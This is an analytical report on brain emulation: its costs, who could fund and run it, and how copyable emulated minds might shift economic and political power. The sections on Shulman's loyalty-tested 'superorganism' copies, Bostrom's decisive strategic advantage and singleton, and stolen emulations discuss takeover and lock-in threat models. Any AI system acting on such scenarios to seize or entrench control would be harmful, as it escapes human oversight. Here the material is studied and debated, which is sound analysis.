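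E11 Bio hopes its protein labels will cut the cost of a mouse connectome at least 100-fold. Marblestone and Payne, whose organisation is E11 Bio, suggest in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that a mouse connectome could soon cost about $30 million. Even at that price, a human connectome would cost $72 billion if cost scales with brain volume. Schons extrapolates similarly from current equipment prices and estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one.

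Researchers would also have to pay to find out the rules by which synapses change. Growing a neuron, stimulating it and measuring the result might cost $30 to $100 if laboratories automated the process. A million measurements would cost around $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. Much of this would be a one-off cost because later emulations could use the same rules.

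The table gives a rough budget, with expansion microscopy as the cheaper way to image the brain.

| Cost | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes | About $100 billion | Current speeds, $2 million per microscope |
| Or light microscopes for expansion microscopy | $3–4 billion | A design that nobody has built yet |
| Storing the images | $4–5 billion a year | 128-fold compression |
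| Proofreading by people | $130–400 billion | 80 times less work than today's manual rate |
| Or automated proofreading | Small by comparison | Almost no human correction |
| Measuring how synapses change | $0.1–10 billion | 1 million to 100 million measurements |
| Running one emulation | $350 million a year | 20,000 H100s, event-driven software |

With the cheaper options, emulating one brain and running the emulation for a year would cost about $8 billion to $20 billion. This excludes failed attempts, developing the new microscopes and the animal emulations that would have to come first. Schons estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost about $100 million, and a mouse about $1 billion. He puts the first human emulation in the tens of billions but says it could easily cost ten times more. That estimate is no higher than his estimate for a human connectome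 alone, presumably because he expects equipment to become much cheaper by the 2040s.

### Who has enough computers?

Until recently, an organisation that wanted this much computing power would probably have been a government. But the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year over this period, while public capacity grew 1.8-fold. About three-quarters of the total capacity is in the United States, and China has the next largest share.

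Ownership is also concentrated within the private sector. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The next table shows how many emulations various organisations could run if each emulation needed 20,000 H100s. The figures for the AI developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover all the computing power the developers use, including what they rent. The world total comes from another Epoch AI estimate and counts only chips that were probably in operation.

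| Organisation | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Emulations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 87 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 79 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 60 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 50 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 31 |
| All of Google, including DeepMind | 5 million | 250 |
| World | 16 million | 800 |

These numbers are upper limits because they assume a company would stop doing everything else. They are also imprecise, as DeepMind's capacity could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, but memory is the main constraint on an event-driven emulation. A company could therefore run more or fewer emulations than the table suggests, depending on how much memory its chips have relative to their speed.

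Still, the cost of running a single emulation would be small for any of these companies. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and running one emulation for a year would cost 0.7% of that. But OpenAI already has uses for its chips, so an emulation would have to be worth more than the research or revenue it displaced. About half of the company's computing in 2025 went on serving customers.

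Governments could run an emulation too, but only a few copies at a time. The supercomputer El Capitan has enough fast memory for between one and five human-scale models, although it may be too slow to run even one in real time. A leading public supercomputer costs about $600 million, roughly the price of 20,000 AI chips and their supporting equipment, so a government that wanted one emulation could buy another machine. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a survey by an American think tank, found that more state-backed AI computing projects were announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

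Organisations can rent this hardware from cloud companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for most of their computing. Renting 20,000 H100s for a month would cost about $29 million, which a large foundation or a wealthy individual could pay. So if someone published a working emulation, many more organisations could afford to run it briefly than to develop it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that governments increasingly lack data on the computers in their own countries, because companies disclose less about their systems than public laboratories do.

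### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Europe has tried to simulate a brain with a large, centrally planned programme. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a Swiss university, to build a detailed digital model of a rodent brain. In 2009 he said publicly that a model of a human brain could follow within ten years. The European Union adopted related goals in its Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

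Many neuroscientists objected to the Human Brain Project soon after it began. In July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience from its core programme, more than 150 researchers signed an open letter to the European Commission and threatened to boycott the project. Hundreds more signed later. They argued that the project was too narrow, that trying to simulate a whole human brain was premature, and that too few people controlled the money. A mediation committee agreed with much of this in 2015, and the project replaced the three-person board that ran it.

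The Human Brain Project then put more of its effort into shared tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had cost about €600 million and had not produced a simulated human brain. It left behind detailed brain atlases, the EBRAINS research platform and the SpiNNaker line of neuromorphic computers, whose second-generation design Jülich now uses.

Blue Brain, whose Swiss government funding ended in 2024, produced some of the most detailed large brain models so far. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a recent one that covers part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons (about 2% of those in a rat's brain) and 14.2 billion synapses. The team had no connectome, so it placed 60 types of cell according to measured densities and gave them realistic branches. It then put synapses where branches came close together and removed enough to match the densities in real tissue.

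The model produced spontaneous activity similar to that of a living animal, and the team used it to recreate five laboratory experiments. But two of the five had helped to calibrate the model, so they were not independent tests. The team also had to fill gaps with data from mice, older rats and other parts of the cortex. For example, it tested the model with signals from the whiskers, although a different region from the one modelled mainly handles them. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised the project for building a brain that was only "realistically connected in the statistical sense".

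More money would probably not have saved the original plan. In 2013 the only complete connectome of an adult animal was the worm's, and expansion microscopy was still two years away. A bigger budget could have paid for faster computers and more modellers, but the modellers would still have had to guess the missing wiring. The €600 million was also far too little for a human emulation. It would pay for less than two years of running one, even if somebody else had already built it.

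The dispute also shows one way public funding constrains such a project. Outside scientists knew how the project planned to spend public money, and they could appeal to the body that paid for it. A company using its own money could keep its plans secret, and outsiders would have no comparable funder to appeal to.

### Who pays for emulation work now?

Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in the past ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. Apple spent about 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period. Only a small part of the neuroscience money goes to emulation, probably at most tens of millions of dollars a year.

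Governments pay for much of the underlying science. The largest funder of neuroscience is the US National Institutes of Health, whose BRAIN CONNECTS programme pays for the mouse mapping described in the previous section. That programme is part of the American BRAIN Initiative, whose annual budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. China's national brain project, which began in 2021, had an initial five-year budget of about 5 billion yuan ($750 million). Japan planned to spend about 40 billion yen over ten years on a project that began in 2014 and centred on the marmoset, a small monkey. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a publicly funded effort to move from the first vertebrate connectomes "to the mouse and beyond". These programmes aim to understand brains and treat disease, and none has a budget close to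 the cost of a human emulation.

Philanthropists fund some of the work closest to emulation. E11 Bio is a focused research organisation, a non-profit that works like a startup on one technical problem and shares its results openly. The Fieldcrest Foundation and the Foresight Institute paid for Zanichelli and colleagues' review of the field. Companies also contribute. Google helped develop the combined zebrafish dataset, which has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

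A few startups have emulation as their main goal. The best known is Eon Systems, the San Francisco company behind the fly video that drew criticism in March 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 fly brain study, owns shares in Eon. He also co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' review, which discloses the connection. This doesn't make the review unreliable, but several of the people best placed to judge the field's prospects also work in it or raise money for it. Schons advises on biotechnology and AI professionally, and Payne's roadmap is also an appeal for partners.

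AI companies might pay for brain emulation to make their systems more human-like. Payne lists this among the main benefits of mapping mammalian brains, and E11 Bio is looking for partners who want to use its data for this purpose. An AI company could start with a partial emulation, which copies only some useful mechanisms and might never need a complete scan of a human brain.

As the work gets larger, fewer organisations will be able to take part. Wellcome expects that only a handful of centres worldwide would image a whole mouse brain, although many more could help analyse the data. For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues envisage facilities the size of semiconductor factories, with thousands of microscopes running in parallel.

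Zanichelli and colleagues also think that a successful mouse emulation would probably trigger massive investment in a human one, so today's small budgets are a poor guide to who would pay at that point. A company that spends $50 billion a year on computing could cover the lower part of Schons's estimate for a human emulation with one year of that spending.

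## How would working emulations change who holds power?

Governments and companies depend on large numbers of people who can quit, strike, leak secrets or refuse an order. Owning emulations could make them less dependent on such people. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that copied workers would drive down wages and shift income to the owners of capital. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term risks of AI, argued that copies of one loyal person could replace officials and soldiers. Bostrom argued that whoever first builds superhuman minds might get too far ahead for anyone to stop. All three arguments depend on copies being cheap enough to run in large numbers, which they would not be at $40,000 an hour.

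### How copying could push down wages

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes an emulated contract lawyer who hears from someone offering to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have all her skills but would have to find its own job. If she expects it to earn enough for a life worth living, she may agree, even if the copy has to borrow money for its own computer and repay it from its wages. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes their pay down, until pay reaches the lowest level at which she would accept another copy. Even if most emulated people refused to live on so little, copies of the few who agreed could fill the whole profession. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who will work for very little.

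Hanson later explained the result to Gizmodo. The wage for a job falls to

w = h + T/n + p,

where h is the cost of renting and running the computer, T is the cost of training an emulation for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. With many copies and some competition, the last two terms become small and the wage approaches h. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulations ("ems"), estimated that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the hardware cost. He assumed that by then companies would have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust the emulations.

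Working emulations could shift income from workers to the owners of chips and data centres. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how this might happen. At first, an emulation could earn more than its hardware costs to rent, so people would keep making copies. The extra copies would push wages down and the price of computing up until an emulation's wage barely covered its hardware. Most of that wage would then go to the hardware's owner.

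That gain would shrink if factories could build computers as fast as people wanted them, and the income would go instead to the owners of whatever was hardest to expand. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a related point about artificial general intelligence. The world's supply of computing doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Digital workers would therefore multiply faster than the equipment they work with, so each additional worker would add less to output and wages would fall.

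If emulations competed for work, owning them might be less profitable than owning computers. Hanson points out that low wages would leave little profit from enslaving emulations after paying for the hardware. But an organisation with the world's only human emulation could charge slightly less than a human worker and keep whatever remained after hardware costs. Competition might also develop slowly. If each human connectome after the first still cost $10 billion, the low end of Schons's estimate, scanning 1,000 people would cost $10 trillion. Until scanning became far cheaper, a few projects would decide whom to copy and what to charge.

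The people who are scanned might become extremely influential. Hanson wrote in 1994 that if scanning was expensive and copying cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen people could fill almost every kind of job. In the 2016 book he expects most wages to go to 1,000 "clans", each consisting of every copy of one person. But a clan has bargaining power only if the law lets its members own their earnings and refuse to be copied. The first emulation might also not be a copy of one person. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds a human emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, none of whom could claim to be the original.

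Human workers might do well at first. In Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, expensive machines first take the few jobs where they have the biggest advantage, which makes other workers more productive and raises their wages. Wages may start to fall once machines can do most jobs. Emulations without good robot bodies would compete with programmers before they competed with cleaners.

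In *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson expects most humans to retire and live comfortably on their investments. Total wealth would grow very quickly, so someone with a typical share of the world's capital could lose their wages and still become richer. If voters demanded protection, he would rather tax emulations and compensate those who lose out than ban copying.

Many people own little apart from their ability to work. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, people without capital would have to rely on charity or redistribution. They would also have less power to demand redistribution, because a strike achieves little when the employer can copy a replacement. Countries without large computers would be in a similar position, with no world government to redistribute income to them. If emulations were distributed like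 today's AI computing, countries other than the United States would together have only about a quarter of them.

### How many copies could there be?

Projections based on the AI 2027 forecast put the world's stock of AI chips at 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At 20,000 per emulation, the whole stock could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it could run 20.

The emulations could run only somewhat faster than a person, because the software has to finish each 0.1-millisecond step of brain activity before starting the next. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate each step. It has 100 microseconds per step at human speed and 20 at five times human speed, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times human speed it has 10, which is too little for the calculations alone. Spreading the neurons over more chips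 would help but would cost more. At 100 times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Hanson expects emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed, which would need very different hardware.

Even five times human speed is optimistic, given that the fastest published human-scale simulation with a known speed took 65 seconds to simulate one second. But if an emulation could work at five times human speed around the clock, with its owner resetting it to a rested state whenever it got tired, it would do 5 × 168 = 840 hours of work a week, as much as 21 people working 40 hours each. All 2,000 emulations would replace about 42,000 people, and 20 would replace 420.

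This is far too few to affect wages in a world with more than three billion workers. The next table shows how the numbers change if emulations need fewer chips, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Chips per emulation | Cost per hour | Copies using all 40 million chips | Copies using 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (current estimate) | $40,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 200 | $400 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
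| 1 | $2 | 40 million | 400,000 |

Hanson's wage argument starts to apply between the second and third rows. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. An hour of an emulation's work would cost $40,000 at human speed or $8,000 at five times human speed, so the price would have to fall 40- to 200-fold to match. If it fell tenfold every 6.5 years, as the cost of supercomputing did between 2008 and 2024, that would take 10 to 15 years. But Hanson expects emulations to dominate the economy only once they cost substantially less than human subsistence wages. Reaching even $2 an hour would take 23 to 28 years at the same pace. Both estimates are probably too short, because memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic.

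Compressing the emulation might get there sooner. Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the output of one H100, is probably enough to do what a brain does. An owner could try to reach that level by distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. Imitating what a person does over the next few seconds may be fairly easy, but it is much less clear that a small network could learn how someone's beliefs and loyalties develop over years. The training data would also be expensive, because each simulated year would cost $70 million to $350 million.

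### Copies that a ruler could trust

Shulman's argument is about loyalty as well as cost. Because an emulation is software, its owner can save its state and return to it later. A government could use this to staff sensitive posts:

1. Make copies of a promising candidate and put them through psychological tests and staged situations, while also watching what happens inside the software.
2. Save the version that proves loyal.
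3. Run new copies of that version for short periods.
4. Delete each copy before its experiences change its loyalties, and start again from the saved version.

This works best if the copies accept being deleted. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks some people already have suitable attitudes. Someone might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out, or be willing to die for their country as long as other copies carried on their life's projects.

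Shulman suggests that a government could copy the saved version billions of times to create an army, police force and bureaucracy with identical loyalties. It could even make one copy for each of the other residents, which would allow extremely detailed surveillance. The same system could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or create what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

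Emulations could plausibly make a dictatorship permanent because they would remove several of the usual ways one ends. Officials restored from the same saved state every week would not gradually lose faith in the regime, and soldiers with tested loyalties would be less likely to join a coup. An emulated ruler would not grow old, which is one reason 80,000 Hours worries about emulations locking in one set of values.

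Hanson disagreed with much of this in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He doubts that a mind's values are like a small file that an organisation can easily keep identical in every copy. Constantly returning to one saved version would also stop copies from adapting to different jobs, so the organisation would learn and innovate less. He argues that contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits more easily, because an emulation can agree to the terms of its life before anyone creates it. In his view, Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than ours.

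Hanson's reply is more convincing about companies than about dictatorships. A company that stops learning will lose to its competitors, but a ruler may accept less innovation in exchange for reliable guards. Hanson himself thinks emulations would make strong central rulers more feasible. Leaders could run faster than their subordinates and put short-lived copies of themselves in posts that require trust. They could also reassure suspicious citizens by using what Hanson calls a "safe". A leader and a citizen each put a copy of themselves in a sealed environment, where the leader's copy shows the secret evidence to the citizen's. Both copies are then deleted, and only a yes or no from the citizen's copy comes out.

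At $40,000 an hour per copy, some of Shulman's scheme would be affordable. Testing 1,000 copies for an hour each would cost $40 million, and keeping a saved copy of 1 to 3 petabytes in cloud storage would cost $20,000 to $60,000 a month. A million of these tests would cost $40 billion. Mass surveillance would not be feasible, because giving each of ten million people a watcher would take 200 billion chips. Even if every copy ran five times faster than a person and watched five people, it would take 40 billion chips, which is 1,000 times the projected world stock for 2026.

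A government could afford to run around 20 copies of the same emulation, for about $7 billion a year. They could run the secret police, check other officials' work and control access to the ruler. But they could not patrol streets or put down a protest, so the ruler would still need human soldiers or AI-controlled machines. Because the copies would be identical, a lie or an argument that turned one against the ruler might turn all of them, and after a reset they would not remember the previous attempt.

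### Would the first project get too far ahead?

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. A project with this advantage could create a singleton, which the EA Forum defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a crossover point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. He argues that progress would probably accelerate after that point, so the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if the whole process was not especially fast. Emulations might reach such a point if they designed better chips and software, which their owner could then use to run more emulations.

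Whether a lead is decisive depends on how fast the leader grows. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks. If capabilities doubled every three weeks, a six-month head start would make a project about 400 times as capable as an otherwise identical rival, compared with only 1.4 times if they doubled once a year. The faster rate requires factories that can produce emulated workers as quickly as other equipment, which is hard to imagine while the chips for each worker cost about $700 million.

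The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a related objection in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. For comparison, a billion dollars would pay for about three emulations for a year, which could do the work of roughly 60 people.

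Another participant replied that the project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world. It could concentrate on a few military targets, steal resources or disrupt its opponents' ability to coordinate. Christiano thought a government was more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal the world's. He made an exception for a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research capacity became worth more than everything else, a company that had held 0.01% of the world's resources might have 90%.

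A company would also depend on the state it operated in for permission, or at least for electricity. The participants compared such a project to the Manhattan Project, which gave the United States a short monopoly on nuclear weapons. They disagreed about whether the country could have used that monopoly to dominate the world. Grace pointed out that even if it could, a small group inside the project would have found it very hard to do so. Bostrom expects a successful emulation project to be large because it needs many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment, which would make it difficult to hide from a government. A state is therefore more likely than a company acting alone to gain a decisive advantage from emulation, if anyone does.

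Shulman's main worry about rival states is that competition between them would undermine regulation. A country that let people create and delete emulations freely might grow much faster than one that did not, so other countries would have to relax their rules or fall behind. He also thinks superorganisms might be more willing to fight. Suppose a country could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might see it as routine deletion, because it could make new copies once it had built more hardware.

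Shulman's war scenario depends on cheap hardware as well as the copies' unusual values. If each copy ran on a $700 million machine, losing 90% of the machines would be a disaster even if the copies had little fear of deletion, and retaliation might also destroy the power stations and chip factories needed to replace them. In 1994 Hanson saw no clear military implications apart from cheaper labour and the general danger of sudden change, a view that seems closer to the truth at today's costs.

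Emulations might also make it easier for rivals to trust each other. Shulman proposes inspection teams containing copies from both countries, run inside a program that both sides can check. The inspectors would look for treaty violations and could send only short, public messages. Regularly resetting them to a saved state would keep them from taking military secrets home. A few copies might be enough to inspect the most important sites, so this is one of Shulman's few proposals that would not depend on hardware becoming much cheaper.

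### Competition from AI

The strongest reason to doubt that emulations would shift power is that other AI systems would probably do the same work for much less. The 20,000 H100s that one emulation needs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the same hardware could run 200 copies.

The difference in cost is even larger for some tasks. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for less than ten cents, at $10 to $30 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for text). If the memo would take a person three hours, an emulation working at the same speed would cost $24,000 to $120,000. At those prices, the AI model could be the better choice even if it were less capable, because its owner could buy hundreds of thousands of attempts for the price of one memo from the emulation.

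Cheaper hardware would not close this gap, because it would make AI cheaper too. Compressing an emulation might help, but the emulated person would still have abilities that evolution shaped for survival, and much of the brain's activity would still go towards controlling a body. By contrast, developers can train an AI system for the job they want done.

Emulations would probably arrive late unless AI did most of the research. But an organisation with AI scientists good enough to make brain emulation work would already have most of the advantages that emulations are supposed to provide, and its rivals might have them too.

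Hanson's and Shulman's arguments have always depended on emulations arriving before other human-level AI. Hanson's 1994 paper is titled "If Uploads Come First", and in *The Age of Em* he assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrive. Given how much skilled work AI already does, this assumption now looks very unlikely to hold. Shulman has also said that he doesn't expect emulations to come first.

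Most of these mechanisms apply to AI as well, though. Owners can copy, test and reset an AI model just as they could an emulation. The Oxford Martin School's abstract for Shulman's 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applies his superorganism argument to any intelligent software that can replace human workers. Epoch AI's argument about wages doesn't involve brains. People have good reason to worry about copyable workers and perfectly loyal officials, but AI would probably produce both before emulations could.

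### What could an emulation still offer?

Emulations would matter much more if governments stopped the development of more advanced AI but allowed brain research to continue. In Bradley and Saad's scenario, governments respond to a series of AI disasters in the 2030s by banning systems more capable than the best one from 2030. By 2080, emulation has become the most promising legal way to build a human-level mind, and the company behind Emma eventually prepares special editions for "militaries and totalitarian regimes". A ban would remove the cheaper competitor only while it lasted, and once emulations started to work, regulators might extend the ban to them.

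The scenario also needs much cheaper computing. In one stage of testing, Emma goes through about 10 million years of simulated experience in just under two years. At five times human speed, this would take about a million emulations running at once, which would need 20 billion of today's chips. That is 500 times the projected world stock for 2026, although better hardware might well make such testing possible by 2080.

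Some work might require a human because people value having a human do it. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes, thinks much of a doctor's future job will be to persuade, motivate and comfort patients. But a living doctor would do this for far less than $8,000 an hour.

The remaining reason to want an emulation is that it copies a particular person. A ruler might want a dead adviser's judgement, or might trust a brother more than any AI system. A few copies could be enough, and someone who controls a country may not care that each one costs $350 million a year. If the best AI systems came from a foreign company, the ruler might also suspect them of hidden loyalties, and an emulation of a trusted relative could seem safer.

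Copying a specific person would take longer than building a generic emulation, and the relative would have to die for the scan. The result might also not be the same person. Antidepressants and lack of sleep can noticeably change someone's mood or memory, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses might pass a loyalty test and later develop a different personality. As 80,000 Hours notes, it is also unclear whether human motives would survive in a strange digital environment, and humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with.

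An ageing dictator might still decide to be scanned. Someone who expects to die soon has little to lose from a destructive scan, and an emulation might seem better than leaving the country to a successor. But the country would have no ruler for at least as long as the scan took. The generals and officials left in charge would have to decide whether to switch the emulation on and whether to obey it.

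## Would the research be safer sooner or later, open or closed?

On today's chips, a human emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, too much to replace many people, but human emulation is probably decades away. If computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every 6.5 years, as supercomputing did between 2008 and 2024, the emulation would cost about $16 an hour in 2048, roughly Schons's optimistic date. It would cost more if memory improved more slowly than arithmetic, as it has so far. At $16 an hour, the first working emulation would immediately be cheaper than most professionals. Some researchers want emulation early mainly for this reason, so that it arrives while computing is still too expensive for it to replace many people. Others would rather slow the research down, because it might help AI developers long before it produced an emulation.

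### Hardware overhang

Computers keep improving while scientists wait for a breakthrough, so when it comes there may already be enough computing power to run thousands of copies of a new kind of mind. This stock of computing power is called a hardware overhang. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) used the idea in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* to question a popular argument that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI before 2060.

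Sandberg summarised his and Shulman's reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If AI is limited by hardware, someone will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough machine, and it will use nearly all of that machine. The number of copies can then grow only as fast as the supply of computers. If it is limited by missing ideas about software, the first human-level AI will need only a small part of the available hardware, so its owner can run many copies immediately. Anyone pessimistic about software should therefore expect human-level AI to come late and change the world suddenly. They found it hard to defend a forecast that was both late and gradual.

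A small example shows how much this matters. Let M be the capacity of the largest machine, C the capacity one emulation needs, and g the factor by which the largest machine grows each year. The number of copies that fit on it t years after the first success is

N = (M/C) × g^t.

If the first emulation needs the whole machine, its owner starts with one copy. Reaching 1,000 copies would take about 15 years at the rate the fastest supercomputers improved from 2008 to 2024, or seven years at the recent growth rate of private AI computing, 2.7-fold a year, so governments would have years to respond. If the first emulation needs only a thousandth of the machine, its owner can run 1,000 copies on the first day, before governments have any time to respond.

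A modest computing overhang already exists. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, xAI's Colossus could have run ten copies in March 2025, and the world's AI chips could have run about 800 at the end of that year. These numbers will keep growing for as long as neuroscience lags behind computing hardware.

Sandberg thought emulation might avoid an overhang because, unlike AI, it seemed to depend mostly on hardware and scanning. He therefore suggested speeding it up as a gentler alternative to a late AI breakthrough. But he also warned that emulation would have the same overhang if neuroscience turned out to be the bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues found that data is now the main barrier, which suggests that emulation will have this overhang.

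The 2010 argument also leaves out the computing needed to produce the mind. AI developers use far more computing to train a model than to run one copy of it, so they can run huge numbers of copies straight away, even if training the model stretched their budget. Something similar could happen with emulation if modellers have to run a brain model thousands of times to adjust its parameters. They would need a very large computer to finish in a reasonable time, and could then use it to run many copies at once. An early emulation might therefore not start as slowly as Shulman and Sandberg expected.

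### How often would computing overshoot?

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put numbers on this. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats the process many times. Sandberg's has five inputs:

1. **Level of detail.** The average is around detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level on the 2008 roadmap's scale. This determines how much computing an emulation needs.
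2. **Budget for computing.** It can be anything from $1 million to $1 billion, with a budget of $1–10 million as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. **Price of computing.** Each run fits a curve to a random sample of historical data. The curve rises quickly and eventually levels off.
4. **Scanning.** Serious work starts at some point in the 30 years after 2014 and typically takes about a decade.
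5. **Neuroscience.** Work on turning scans into models starts at the same time, but how long it takes is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements does:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)).

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, then repeated the exercise with other assumptions about hardware. The dates below leave out scenarios in which emulation never arrives.

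| Hardware assumption | Median arrival | Middle half of dates | Computing arrives last | Computing never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 20% |
| Older price data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually | Never happens |

The steady exponential gives the latest date because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. In the main version, emulation before 2040 has a 2.4% chance.

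Sandberg defines overshoot as the number of emulations that $1 million of computing can run when emulation arrives. If computing is the last requirement to be met, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford one emulation. In 43% of the main scenarios, scanning or neuroscience arrives last, when sufficient computing is already available. Overshoots are most often below 1,000, but a quarter of cases reach several billion and a tenth reach 10^16.

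The largest overshoots are not credible. In the most optimistic 5% of hardware scenarios, one dollar buys at least 3 × 10^52 instructions per second by 2100. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of matter used as an atomic-scale computer, so a dollar's worth of computer would have to exceed that limit by a factor of trillions. He also doubts these scenarios, and says the model largely combines his own guesses.

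The model is more useful for showing how the order in which the technologies are ready affects how much warning there is. If computing is last, working emulations of small animals will appear years before anyone can afford a human one. If neuroscience is last, success could come suddenly in a field that most people had stopped watching. If scanning is last, there may be only a few scanned brains, and a very large number of emulations could be copies of the same few people.

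### The case for early and open research

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) turned these ideas into policy advice in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the underlying technologies arrive. They thought earlier research would generally be safer because slower processors would make the effects more gradual.

They also argue, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may help. Scans would accumulate before anyone could run them, so the first generation of emulations would include more people. This could make it harder for copies of one person, or of a few people chosen by one company, to fill every important job.

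These two recommendations conflict. If scanning comes first and understanding last, neuroscience is the final bottleneck, and in Sandberg's model this can lead to large overshoots with little warning. A government that followed the second recommendation could end up with a more varied population of emulations, but they would all appear at once on cheap hardware. In any case, scans costing tens of billions of dollars each would not accumulate quickly.

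It may also be impossible to run a brain that nobody understands. In the comments on a 2026 essay discussed below, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares doing so to simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor. He says even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong that way in real time. An efficient emulation would need a much simpler description of what the brain's parts do, and finding one requires a good deal of understanding.

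Eckersley and Sandberg's remaining advice depends on computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. Likewise, sharing emulation technology makes it safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but may make it more dangerous if they cannot. They see some arguments that such security is achievable, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

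### Could anyone keep the computers secure?

Anyone stealing enough computing for an emulation today would need about 20,000 closely connected H100s, and the owner would soon notice. On the price trend above, the same emulation in 2048 would run on hardware costing about as much as eight H100s do now. The operator of a large data centre might not notice a theft that small. Delay therefore makes stolen computing more dangerous, even if security stays the same.

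A thief could also take the emulation itself. Copying 1 to 3 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 9 to 28 days, long enough for a competent security team to notice. But someone who works at the data centre could carry the data out on disks.

Cyberattacks are probably getting easier. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, show AI systems becoming better at breaking into simulated computer networks. A system that succeeds in these tests may still be unable to break into a well-defended data centre.

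This trend also does not show that computer insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", the condition under which Eckersley and Sandberg would worry about openness. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own systems' weaknesses, and a company with a valuable emulation would have people watching for intruders. But anyone who accepted the 2014 argument for openness because computers seemed securable should be less confident in it now, at least until defenders catch up.

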